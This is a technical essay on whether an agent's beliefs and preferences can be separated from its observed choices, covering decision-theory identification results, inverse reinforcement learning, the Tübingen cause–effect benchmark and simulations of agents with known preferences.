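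The theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker leaves even more open. In Savage's theory agents rank acts, but in Bolker's theorem, as McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) note in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, they rank propositions, such as "it will rain". A proposition's value V is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For suitable constants a, b, c and d, we can replace P and V with

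P′ = P × (cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

without changing the ranking. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally probable and have values of −1 and 1. If a = 1, b = 0, c = ½ and d = 1, rain now has a probability of ¼ and a value of −2, while dry weather has a probability of ¾ and a value of ⅔. Rain still ranks below dry weather, and the average is still 0. Nesov described the same kind of mixing of beliefs and values. The extra freedom disappears only if values have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

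### Clara's four exchange rates

Observing an agent under varying information, tastes or tasks can reveal part of what a single set of choices does not determine. The example below is worked out from the expected-utility formula and is not a published theorem.

Clara is going out for the evening, and an observer offers her two kinds of lottery ticket. A rain ticket gives her a 1 per cent chance of a free taxi home if it rains, and a dry ticket gives her the same chance if it stays dry. The observer finds out how many dry tickets she would accept in exchange for one rain ticket. If she maximises expected utility, that number is

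P(rain) U(rain) / P(dry) U(dry)

where U is how much better a taxi is than walking home in that weather.

Before she hears the forecast, Clara thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, so her odds of rain are 1. After a forecast of rain, her odds are 4. On some evenings she wears boots, and a taxi is worth the same to her in any weather. On others she wears suede shoes that rain would damage, and a taxi is worth three times as much in the rain. The observer sees only the exchange rates:

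| | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Boots | 1 | 4 |
| Suede shoes | 3 | 12 |

The forecast multiplies the rate by 4 whichever shoes Clara wears, and the suede shoes multiply it by 3 whether or not she has heard the forecast. If the forecast changes only her beliefs and the shoes change only her utilities, the observer has recovered both effects exactly. By Bayes' rule, the factor of 4 means she thinks this forecast is four times as likely on rainy evenings as on dry ones.

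Her starting belief remains unknown. The table also fits a Clara whose odds of rain are 2 before the forecast (a two-thirds chance) and 8 after it, and whose utility ratios are ½ in boots and 3/2 in suede. We can multiply all the odds by any positive number and divide all the utility ratios by it without changing the table. Savage's assumption would pick out one answer, but the answer depends on the row. An analyst who applies it to the boots infers starting odds of 1, and one who applies it to the suede shoes infers 3.

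The table can also refute the assumption that beliefs and utilities vary independently. Suppose the bottom right number were 20. The forecast would then multiply the rate by 4 when Clara wears boots and by almost 7 when she wears suede. No set of odds and utility ratios fits those numbers, because any set that fits the other three cells puts 4 × 3 = 12 in the last one. Clara might take forecasts more seriously when she has more to lose, or she might not weigh utilities by probabilities at all.

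A 12 in the last cell is weaker evidence. A forecast of rain might double Clara's odds of rain and, by leading her to expect heavier rain, also double the value of a taxi to her. The rate would then rise by a factor of 4 in both rows, and the observer would attribute the whole increase to the odds. The observer also cannot tell from the four numbers which changes concern beliefs, and has to know already that a forecast is information and a pair of shoes is not. Causal de Finetti also relies on variation between settings, but there the researcher observes the cause and the effect separately, whereas Clara's observer sees only the product of odds and value.

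### Recovering the starting belief

How often Clara expects to hear each forecast depends on her starting belief. Suppose a forecast of rain multiplies her exchange rate by 4 and a forecast of dry weather divides it by 4. She must think that the forecaster predicts rain on 80 per cent of rainy evenings and 20 per cent of dry ones, since no other pair of percentages gives both factors. If her starting chance of rain is p, she expects to hear a forecast of rain with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which is 50 per cent if p is ½ and 60 per cent if p is ⅔. An observer who knew which figure she expected could tell the two Claras apart.

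*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) proves a general result of this kind. It uses stochastic choice, meaning how often the agent picks each option. Choices under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other, identify both the beliefs and the state-dependent utilities. If the observer knows how the signals relate to the states, one source is enough. Tsakas explains that Lu's method uses the frequency of the observed choices to estimate how often the agent expects each signal. This works for employers, lenders and doctors, who make many similar decisions, but not for a single event such as the husband's recovery.

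The estimate also requires the agent to expect signals about as often as they occur. Suppose Clara expects forecasts of rain on 60 per cent of evenings, but they occur on 50 per cent. An observer who uses the true figure will infer that her initial probability of rain is one-half, when it is two-thirds. The method therefore brings back a limited form of rational expectations.

Tsakas has a method for single events. The husband enters a drug trial with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he received, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way. An experimenter can therefore offer her one set of bets on drug versus placebo that counts only if he recovers, and another that counts only if he does not. The unknown value of money cancels out within each set.

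Suppose the bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at 80 per cent if he recovered and 40 per cent if he did not. She knows that the overall chance is 50 per cent. If x is her probability that he recovers, then 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5, so x = 0.25. Her probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Since he has a 50 per cent chance of getting the placebo, she puts his chance of recovery on it at 0.05/0.5, or 10 per cent, which is also what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial.

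The drug in this example is a *proxy*, and the theorem rests on three assumptions about it. The agent must not care about the proxy once she knows the state, some result of the proxy must leave her original belief unchanged, and she must accept the proxy's known overall probability. When there are two states, the proxy then identifies her belief if and only if she thinks the proxy and the state are related. An experimenter cannot confirm any of the three assumptions from her choices. For example, the first would fail if the drug had lasting side effects. Tsakas responds that the experimenter can look for a proxy that makes the assumptions plausible, such as a gene that affects recovery and nothing else. The method replaces an assumption about how much the wife cares about her husband's health with a more believable one about a gene or a pill.

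An older approach lets the agent influence the state, for instance by paying for physiotherapy. Baccelli (2019) concludes that this is not enough, in general, to identify beliefs when utility depends on the state.

Preferences over causal interventions may reveal more. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) imagine a tribe that gets up before dawn every day to perform a ritual, convinced that the sun would not rise without it. The sun always rises, so nothing contradicts the belief. An observer might conclude that the tribe simply enjoys the ritual. The paper reports a 2024 theorem by Halpern and Piermont that if an agent's preferences over interventions satisfy certain axioms, they reveal both its utility function and its causal beliefs. The observer could, for example, ask the tribe to choose between performing the ritual and staying in bed with the sunrise guaranteed.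 Nobody can guarantee a sunrise, so the choice would be hypothetical, which is weaker evidence than a real one.

### Uncorrelated beliefs and utilities

A stronger version of independence could determine Clara's starting belief without a proxy. It assumes that, for every agent, log probabilities and log utilities are uncorrelated across states. The information-geometric rule for cause and effect uses a similar assumption. The argument below is again a worked deduction, and it treats Clara as a separate agent for each combination of forecast and shoes.

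Two states are too few, because the covariance is then proportional to the difference between the two log-probabilities times the difference between the two log-utilities. It is zero only if Clara thinks both states equally likely or values a taxi equally in both, so her beliefs and utilities could not both vary freely if the covariance had to be zero.

We therefore need a third state. Let the states be dry weather, drizzle and a downpour, in that order. Clara's beliefs are in the proportions 1 : 4 : 2 before a new forecast and 1 : 16 : 4 after it. A taxi is worth the same to her in all three when she wears boots, and 1 : 1 : 8 when she wears suede. The observer sees the products:

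| | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Boots | 1 : 4 : 2 | 1 : 16 : 4 |
| Suede shoes | 1 : 4 : 16 | 1 : 16 : 32 |

The base-2 logarithms of her beliefs before the forecast are 0, 2 and 1, which differ from their average by −1, 1 and 0. Her utilities in suede are 0, 0 and 3, which differ from their average by −1, −1 and 2. Multiplying these deviations state by state and adding the products gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the two are uncorrelated. The forecast doubles the deviations of her log beliefs, so the sum is still zero. Her utilities in boots do not vary across states.

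A rival account fits all four cells. In it, Clara starts with equal probabilities and moves to 1 : 4 : 2 after the forecast, while her utilities are 1 : 4 : 2 in boots and 1 : 4 : 16 in suede. The assumption rules this account out because, when she wears boots after the forecast, her beliefs and utilities are both 1 : 4 : 2 and so are perfectly correlated.

It rules out every other rival too. A rival has to multiply all of Clara's beliefs by one pattern across the states and divide all her utilities by the same pattern. Let b, u and k be the deviations from average of the log-beliefs, the log-utilities and the logarithm of this pattern, and write b·u for the sum of the products over states. The true account has b·u = 0. The rival is uncorrelated only if (b + k)·(u − k) = 0, which simplifies to

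k·u − k·b = k·k

This has to hold for every combination of forecast and shoes. Subtracting the equation for one forecast from the equation for the other shows that k is uncorrelated with the change the forecast made to Clara's beliefs. Doing the same for the shoes shows that k is uncorrelated with the change in her utilities. With three states, deviations from an average can vary in only two independent directions, and these two changes together cover both. Since k is uncorrelated with both changes, it must be zero, so no rival remains. With more states, the agents have to differ in more ways, until the changes in their beliefs and utilities together cover every direction.

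The result depends on how we divide the states. Suppose the observer also records whether a downpour comes with thunder. Clara thinks a downpour is equally likely to come with or without thunder, and she doesn't care which. Her beliefs before the forecast are then 1 : 4 : 1 : 1 over the four states, and her utilities in suede are 1 : 1 : 8 : 8. The same calculation now gives −3 instead of 0, so her true beliefs and utilities are negatively correlated. The observer would therefore reject the right answer, even though Clara has not changed. The assumption would need a rule for choosing the states, and the expected-utility formula does not contain one.

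There is also little reason to expect zero correlation. Severe storms are rarer than drizzle and do more damage, so someone with accurate beliefs and an ordinary dislike of damage will often assign low probabilities to the states where most is at stake. The argument still fails if the correlation is assumed to be zero only on average over agents, because the observer then has one equation instead of several, and with three states a circle of rival accounts satisfies it.

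### Rewards from several tasks

Theorems about agents in several environments usually assume that the agent knows how its actions affect the world. This avoids the problem of beliefs by leaving only the reward function unknown.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an experimenter who can redesign the environment at will. In their example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y when that doesn't lengthen the route. The experimenter cannot tell which from one environment. But if walls make the route to x at least 11 steps long and the agent goes to a nearby y instead, the experimenter learns that the agent values y, and roughly how much compared with x.

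Their general method has two stages. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by giving the agent direct choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjusting α until the agent's choice switches shows where the state lies between the two extremes. Many of these tests can run in the same environment, so about 21 environments are enough to place 100 states to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

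This recovers the reward function up to scale and an added constant, provided the function is not constant. An agent with a constant reward function is indifferent to everything, so it could behave as if it had some other reward function.

The method assumes that the agent plans optimally and believes the stated probabilities. Suppose a state is worth 0.8 to an agent that overestimates every small risk by a factor of two. It switches when it thinks the chance of the worst state is 0.2, which happens when the real chance is 0.1, so the experimenter records a value of 0.9. More gambles of the same kind would not reveal the error.

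Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a different planner. Their agent values randomness in its own choices as well as reward, so it takes every action sometimes and takes better ones exponentially more often. The observer knows how strongly the agent values randomness, which fixes the scale of the rewards. But the agent's policy in one environment still doesn't fully determine them. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the probabilities of the four actions in each state must add up to 1. The other 10 are the total values the agent expects from each state onwards, which the observer can choose freely.

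The gap exists because an action may be attractive for its own sake or for where it leads. In a simplified case, walking along a path is worth x now and reaching the café at the end is worth y one step later. A patient walker counts the next step at 90 per cent of its value, and the walker's choices show that the path is worth 10 in total, so x + 0.9y = 10. An impatient walker with the same tastes counts the next step at 50 per cent, and that walker's choices give x + 0.5y = 6. Subtracting gives y = 10 and x = 1, so both like the café and hardly care about the path. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward function is generally enough to identify it, up to an added constant, if their environments or degrees of patience differ enough.

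Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define "enough" with a condition that an observer can check. They assume the same noisy planner. Two agents and n states give 2n unknown future values, and each combination of state and action gives a linear equation relating them. The observer can recover the reward function up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of these equations are independent (19 for 10 states). The observer must accurately know the probabilities of where each action leads, because small errors in them can change how many equations appear independent.

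Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents is enough if the environment includes something that develops regardless of what the agents do, such as the weather. Adding 5 points to the reward for every rainy day would not change what Ana does, because she can't make it rain. Likewise, under expected utility, adding a constant to all the outcomes in one state changes no choice. This is why an observer can't learn from the wife's insurance decisions how much she wants her husband to recover. An assistant that only reminds Ana about umbrellas doesn't need to know whether she likes rain, but one that books her holidays does. Restricting the reward function to a few features can solve the problem, if the observer has good grounds for choosing them.

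### Beliefs from known goals

When we know what an agent is trying to do, we can infer its beliefs instead. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that take goals as instructions, such as a robot told to repair a machine or else find an engineer. They prove that we can work out how such an agent's environment behaves from its responses to enough goals.

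Their method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For example, a robot might have to choose between the goal of a sticky door opening at most 30 times in 100 attempts and the goal of it opening more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome. By varying the threshold until the robot's choice switches, we can estimate how often the door opens.

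The accuracy depends on n, the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and on δ, its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 80 per cent as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 251 steps, the estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version on agents in a random environment with 20 states. The average error shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though they failed completely at some goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the very next state, its policy gives no information about these probabilities.

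This method recovers the true behaviour of the environment, which competent agents must have learned. To recover the agent's own beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume consistency instead of competence, meaning that the agent nearly maximises its chance of success according to its own model of the world. The same procedure then recovers that model, even if it is wrong. This requires less of the agent than Savage's axioms do, since the agent can plan imperfectly and need not rank all its options. But it does require the agent to adopt whatever goal we give it, and a machine might still have purposes of its own, as a person who accepts an instruction does.

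Planning computes a policy from a goal and a model of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the model, and Richens and colleagues infer the model from the policy and the goal. Each calculation starts with two of the three, but Ana's observer has only the policy.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer can remain uncertain about an agent's beliefs even after seeing its utility. They also assume that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the result. The system knows that the first treatment succeeds for 40 per cent of patients and the second for 60 per cent. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also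 take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level.

Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything observed so far. In one, the first treatment helps 20 per cent of the new patients and the second helps 80 per cent. In the other, the first helps 80 per cent and the second helps 40 per cent. The system may hold either model, so we can't tell from its past decisions which treatment it will choose. But the data limit the second treatment's expected advantage in success rate to between −40 and +80 percentage points, whatever the system believes, compared with −100 and +100 if we knew nothing.

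Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision in the new setting. Ruling one out tends to be easier if the situation that the intervention creates was already common in the data. If nearly all the earlier patients had naturally had the blood pressure that the intervention sets, their results would have limited what the system could believe about the new patients. They also prove that behaviour alone does not reveal whether a system believes its decisions are fair or harmful. Clara's observer therefore learns how she responds to the forecasts she has heard, but not necessarily what she would believe if someone intervened in a way she had never seen.

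### Attributing goals and beliefs together

McGregor and colleagues treat both goals and beliefs as unknown. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which explains a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. They attribute to the system an imagined environment that includes a signal for success. They allow this attribution if the system's policy maximises its chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The attribution doesn't depend on the true environment, so the system's beliefs may be entirely false.

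Goals and beliefs are hard to separate even in sensible cases. Suppose someone wants to tell a friend that dinner is cancelled. She has texted him and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the text arrived. He is at home if it did and at the restaurant if it didn't. She has time for one phone call and rings the restaurant, because if he is at home he already knows. An observer who didn't know about the text would infer that she thinks he is probably at the restaurant, although she puts the chance at only 10 per cent.

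McGregor and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. An attribution that fits an agent now will still fit after the agent acts and observes something, provided we update the attributed beliefs on both the observation and the assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded. They call this *value-laden filtering*. They also prove that there is always another permissible attribution with the same chances of success whose beliefs follow ordinary Bayesian updating, so the observer can describe the same behaviour using either update rule.

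They also prove that every policy fits some attribution, and that a policy is the only optimal one for some attribution exactly when it involves no randomness. The proof for non-random policies uses an environment in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. For instance, Ana might believe that if she ever left her umbrella at home under a black sky, or took it under a grey one, she would never get what she wants. This attribution explains the whole policy by strange beliefs, with a perfectly rational planner and any goal at all, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs explain it by a strange planner or a strange reward function.

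This attribution passes the test I(P:U) ≈ 0, although McGregor and colleagues do not apply it. As with the degenerate pairs, it passes because one part, here the single signal for success, contains almost no information. So assuming that an agent is rational does not make the independence condition sufficient, because the agent's beliefs can be as contrived as any planner. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet determine which attributions are more natural, and suspect that the answer depends on the limits on what real agents can remember and compute.

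## Benchmark tests of the causal methods

The proofs show which causal direction a method would find if its assumptions held. To learn how often those assumptions hold in real data, researchers need pairs of variables whose causal direction they already know. The standard collection is the Tübingen cause–effect pairs, which Mooij and colleagues assembled and described in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*. Each pair is a table with two columns, such as the altitudes and average temperatures of 349 German weather stations. A method receives only the numbers and must pick which column is the cause, so guessing would be right half the time.

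### Where the right answers come from

The first full version had 100 pairs from 37 data sets, and the collection now has 108. Mooij and colleagues chose pairs with at least a few hundred records, a significant causal effect and a direction that was known or obvious. They rarely had experimental results, so they usually decided the direction by imagining an experiment. One pair consists of the type of day (working day or holiday) and the number of cars on a German main road. Declaring a new public holiday would change the traffic, but keeping drivers at home would not change the type of day, so the type of day is the cause.

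Other answers are less certain. Access to clean water lowers infant mortality, but high infant mortality may also attract aid money for clean water. The collection's website, *Database with cause-effect pairs*, does not guarantee that every answer is right.

Many of the pairs are near-duplicates. Seven relate the age of abalone, a sea snail, to its size or weight. Eight relate the latitude of a country's capital to life expectancy, for men and women in four periods. A method that gets one pair in such a group right will probably get the others right too. Mooij and colleagues therefore weight the pairs so that each data set counts once, which gives the 100 pairs a total weight of only 37.

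### Additive noise and information geometry

Mooij and colleagues compared 37 variants of additive-noise and information-geometric methods on the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers. Additive-noise methods examine the errors in predicting one variable from the other, while information-geometric methods examine the slope of the relation between them.

The original additive-noise method was 63 per cent accurate. Its area under the curve (AUC), which also takes account of how confident the method is, was 0.74 ± 0.05. To calculate the AUC, we score each pair by how strongly the data favour the first column as the cause. The AUC is the probability that a pair whose first column is the cause scores higher than a pair whose second column is the cause. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Merely swapping the columns of some pairs can change the AUC, so *LxCIM* (2025)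 proposes a measure that is unaffected by such swaps.

With 37 independent pairs, the accuracy of pure guessing has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so 63 per cent is only 1.6 standard deviations above chance. Mooij and colleagues also tried 37 variants, some of which would do well by luck. Allowing for this, they estimate that it would take about 120 independent pairs for an accuracy of 65 per cent to be statistically significant. By their own account, the collection was too small to show that any of the methods beats guessing.

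The simulations also support the additive-noise method. They used 400 artificial pairs with random functions, noise that was not strictly additive, and measurement error in both variables. The variants with the same kind of independence test as the original scored between 63 and 85 per cent across the real and simulated data, so the method tolerates some violation of its assumptions.

The accuracy of the information-geometric methods varied widely. With one reference distribution, it ranged from below 50 per cent on one simulated set to over 90 per cent on another. On the real pairs, the two original versions beat chance, but with the other reference distribution they lost this advantage when Mooij and colleagues added random noise a billionth the size of each variable's standard deviation. Rounding helps to explain the loss, because it creates repeated values. One of these versions uses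 the logarithms of the gaps between neighbouring values and discards repeats. The noise turns the repeats into separate values about a billionth apart, and the logarithms of these gaps, around −21, outweigh the rest.

One of the best information-geometric variants on the real pairs uses very little information. It essentially labels as the effect whichever variable has the smaller standard deviation relative to its range. Mooij and colleagues call the apparent success of some of these methods on the real pairs "somewhat of a mystery".

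### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have raised the best scores above 70 per cent. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2026) compared 21 methods and variants. The best, SLOPE, scored 73 per cent and the paper's own method, RDMDL, scored 72, while the additive-noise and information-geometric methods scored about 60 and 61. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (Klippert, Huynh and Marx, 2026) extended the additive-noise approach by letting the size of the noise vary with the cause. Its method, LOSCAR, scored 72 per cent, and an earlier method of the same type, ROCHE, scored 77.

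*FoundCause* (2026) instead trains a neural network on simulated data with known causes. The network was right on 76.5 per cent of pairs when every pair counted equally, against 60.3 per cent for SLOPPY, a relative of SLOPE. With the weights for related pairs, SLOPPY scored 69.8 per cent and the network 68.4 per cent.

Several methods appear in two of these comparisons, and their weighted accuracies (in per cent) often disagree:

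| Method | Brogueira and Figueiredo | *FoundCause* | Klippert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCHE | 53.0 | – | 77.3 |
| QCCD | 69.6 | – | 77.1 |
| CAM | 52.3 | – | 57.8 |
| SLOPPY | 72.6 | 69.8 | – |
| RECI | 70.5 | 63.7 | – |
| FoundCause | – | 68.4 | 61.0 |
| CDFM | – | 57.4 | 62.3 |

The 24-point gap for ROCHE is too large to come from the choice of pairs, since both teams used nearly the same ones. It presumably comes from differences in settings or data preparation. A lead of a few points in any one comparison is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

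If the pairs now count as about 40 independent ones, SLOPE's 73 per cent is roughly three standard deviations above guessing. That would be convincing for a single method chosen in advance, but it is less convincing for the best of 21. Twenty of the 21 scored above 50 per cent, but they all used the same pairs and many share the same ideas. Researchers have also been developing methods with this collection in mind for a decade, and Brogueira and Figueiredo point out that a few methods train on it.

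Letting a method leave some pairs undecided does not greatly improve the results. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) applies a statistical test that can do this, and the test was right for about 70 per cent of the pairs it decided.

### Is independence responsible for the success?

SLOPE and RDMDL both look for the causal direction with the shorter total description. If P(X) and P(Y | X) share no information, describing them separately should take no more bits than describing P(Y) and P(X | Y), up to a constant. In practice, both methods add the bits needed to describe the supposed cause to the bits needed to describe the effect given that cause.

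Brogueira and Figueiredo tested four earlier methods, including SLOPE, using only the first of these lengths. The AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.56, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 for the complete methods. Nearly all the methods' success therefore came from measuring how compactly one variable could be described given the other.

RDMDL measures the complexity of the cause more carefully, and both of its lengths are useful predictors. But the theory implies that when one length favours the wrong direction, the other should favour the right direction more strongly. The two disagreed on about 30 per cent of the pairs by weight, and the larger difference favoured the right direction in only 58 per cent of those cases. So the accuracy scores are good evidence that causes and effects differ detectably in data, but weaker evidence that independence of mechanisms is the reason.

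### Rounding and hidden causes

In the Tübingen pairs, the cause often takes fewer distinct values than the effect. The type of day, for example, has two values, while the number of cars has many. A method could therefore do well just by choosing the variable with fewer values as the cause. To check this, Brogueira and Figueiredo rescored RDMDL on pairs in which both variables had at least a third as many distinct values as there were records. These pairs carry 39 per cent of the total weight, and the AUC was 0.845, slightly higher than on the whole collection. Mooij and colleagues instead coarsened the variable with more values until both had the same number, and the original additive-noise method still performed well.

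Hidden common causes are harder to deal with. Mooij and colleagues accept that such causes may account for part of the relation in some pairs. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) identifies a group of pairs that fit a linear model only when a hidden common cause is added. In *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025), Brogueira and Figueiredo judge that 74 per cent of the data sets in the collection involve hidden variables of unknown distribution, such as the genes that make some people taller at every age. Such variables need not be common causes, but Brogueira and Figueiredo argue that they make the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed records unrealistic. Another 15 per cent are time series, in which successive records depend on one another.

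Simulations suggest that a method can still work when there is a hidden common cause. In one of the artificial sets from Mooij and colleagues, a hidden variable typically affects both columns as strongly as the cause affects the effect. LOSCAR scored 82 per cent on this set and 79 per cent on a similar one without the hidden variable. FoundCause scored only 47 per cent on the set with the hidden variable, although its designers meant it to handle hidden common causes.

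These tests measure only whether the methods can identify which of two variables is the cause when one does affect the other. Mooij and colleagues do not claim that the methods can tell a real effect from a correlation due entirely to a common cause. This matters for agents because a person's upbringing could shape both their beliefs and preferences without either affecting the other.

### Simulations that give the answer away

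*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) shows that in the simulated networks researchers use to test methods for many variables, the variances can unintentionally reveal the causal order. Suppose A causes B, B causes C and C causes D. If A has a variance of 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise with a variance of 1, the four variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance then gives the causal order.

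In simulations with typical settings, on average more than 94 per cent of causal paths had a larger variance at the end than at the start. Reisach and colleagues wrote a simple program that sorts variables by variance and then uses regression to decide which ones to connect. It performed as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent methods for learning causal networks. When the researchers *standardised* the data, rescaling every variable to a variance of 1, both methods failed to recover the true network. In real measurements of proteins in cells, variance increased along only 57 per cent of paths, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

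A clue that depends on a variable's variance is useless when the units are arbitrary. For example, recording altitude in kilometres instead of metres divides its variance by a million without changing what causes what.

The criticism does not undermine the scores for additive-noise methods on the Tübingen pairs, because changing the units does not affect whether errors are independent of a predictor, and both Mooij and colleagues and Klippert and colleagues standardised every variable. But standardising does not remove every clue to the causal direction from simulated networks. In the chain from A to D, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87 in any units, so they still increase in the causal direction. Reisach and colleagues show that a rule based on this pattern does better than chance.

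Accuracy on simulated pairs also poorly predicts accuracy on real ones. In Brogueira and Figueiredo's 2026 comparison, the LCUBE method was right every time on five simulated sets but only 59 per cent of the time on the Tübingen pairs. SLOPE, the most accurate method on the real pairs, scored between 7 and 28 per cent on the same five sets. A score of 7 per cent means that the method detects a difference between cause and effect but consistently gets the direction wrong.

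Physical test equipment avoids some of these problems. The Light Tunnel is an apparatus of light sources, polarisers and sensors with 20 variables and 39 known causal links. Klippert and colleagues tested two versions of their procedure on it, both using the same prediction model. The version that assumed additive noise produced a causal order that put 38 of the 39 links backwards. The version that let the size of the noise vary put 12 backwards. Both versions look for errors that are independent of the causes, so the difference came from the assumed form of the noise.

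*CausalRivers* (2025) addresses the shortage of real data with measurements from 1,160 river stations in eastern Germany and Bavaria, from which researchers can draw thousands of small networks with known causal links. The stations report every 15 minutes, however, so a method can use time order, which most of the Tübingen pairs do not provide. The data also cover only one kind of physical process.

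### Pairs that involve human judgement

Two of the original 100 pairs have a person's judgement as the effect. In one, experimenters showed people computer-generated faces at 15 steps between female and male, and recorded 4,499 answers about which sex the face was. The causal direction is certain because the experimenters chose the faces. In the other, a medical expert invented patients with various symptoms and then diagnosed them, so the symptoms caused the diagnoses, although in real patients the disease causes the symptoms.

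Even in these pairs, both columns are observable. The first pair records the face and the answer, but not how male the face looked to the person or how much they cared about answering correctly. The same answer could come from someone who saw the face clearly or from someone who pressed a button just to finish the session.

For measurable quantities, such as temperature, rainfall and the weight of a snail, the better methods are right often enough to provide weak evidence about causal direction. If both directions seem equally likely beforehand, a method with 70 per cent accuracy raises the probability of the direction it picks from 50 to 70 per cent. These results do not test the principle on Ana's beliefs and preferences, which are both hidden. A comparable benchmark would need agents whose beliefs and preferences someone knows without inferring them from behaviour.

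## Simulations with agents whose preferences are known

The designers of a simulated agent know its preferences and beliefs because they chose them. Most of these agents move one square at a time on a grid towards places that carry rewards. None of the studies below ranked explanations by how little information their two parts share. But several of the methods assume some form of independence, and some of the wrong explanations in these studies would fail an independence test.

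### Doughnuts and a closed noodle shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) modelled a walker in a small town with doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. The walker may be wrong about which places are open and may give in to temptation. The temptation comes from *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

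Suppose k is 1, doughnuts are worth 6 and a meal at the café is worth 10. When the doughnuts are five steps away and the café is seven, the walker values them at 6/6 = 1 and 10/8 = 1.25, and sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the café two steps away, the walker values the doughnuts at 6 and the meal at 10/3, or about 3.3, and goes in. A walker who foresees this takes a longer route that avoids the door.

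Evans and colleagues' program calculates how probable the observed routes are under many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and randomness. In one test, a walker ate doughnuts on two trips and reached the café on a third by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that the walker preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as random.

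Evans and colleagues compared these answers with human judgements rather than with a planted reward function. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent (give or take 7 points) thought the walker preferred the café. That is close to the program's figure but also compatible with an even split.

The program's prior treats utilities and beliefs as independent, with every value in a fixed range equally likely. This does not separate them. Suppose an observer uses the same method on Ana, letting the probability she gives to rain range from 0 to 1 and her dislike of a soaking range from 0 to 20. She then leaves her umbrella at home on a grey morning, so the probability times the dislike must be below 1. The average dislike over the remaining combinations is about 4.9. With an upper limit of 100 instead of 20, it would be about 17.8. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the upper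 limit the observer happened to choose.

### Mixed-up buttons

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, gave a simulated user false beliefs about what its actions do. The user moves around a 7-by-7 grid with four buttons but has them mixed up, so that "left", for example, really moves it down. It plans almost perfectly given what it believes the buttons do. Any of the 49 squares can be the target, which gives 49 tasks.

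The researchers first use training tasks with a known target to infer the beliefs that best explain the user's button presses. They then keep those beliefs fixed and infer the reward function in a task where they do not know it. With 1,000 recorded attempts per task, the method accurately recovered how the user believed the controls worked, and it improved with more training tasks. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the user understands the controls, failed to find the reward function, but it succeeded when the researchers gave it the recovered beliefs. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

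In a second simulation, the user steers a dot toward a target but ignores inertia. The user thinks the keys set the dot's velocity, but they set its acceleration, so the dot swings back and forth around the target. The method recovered all eight numbers that describe how the user imagines the dot moves.

With only one training task, the method can wrongly infer that the user expects every button to lead straight to the target, even when the target is given. Such beliefs contain the target's location, so they share information with the reward function, whereas a belief that "left" means "down" does not. An independence test could in principle reject the false explanation, but specifying one square out of 49 takes only about 5.6 bits, which is too little to detect in a single case. The dependence becomes obvious over many tasks, because the inferred beliefs change whenever the target moves.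 Reddy and colleagues rule out the false explanation by fitting one set of beliefs to all the tasks.

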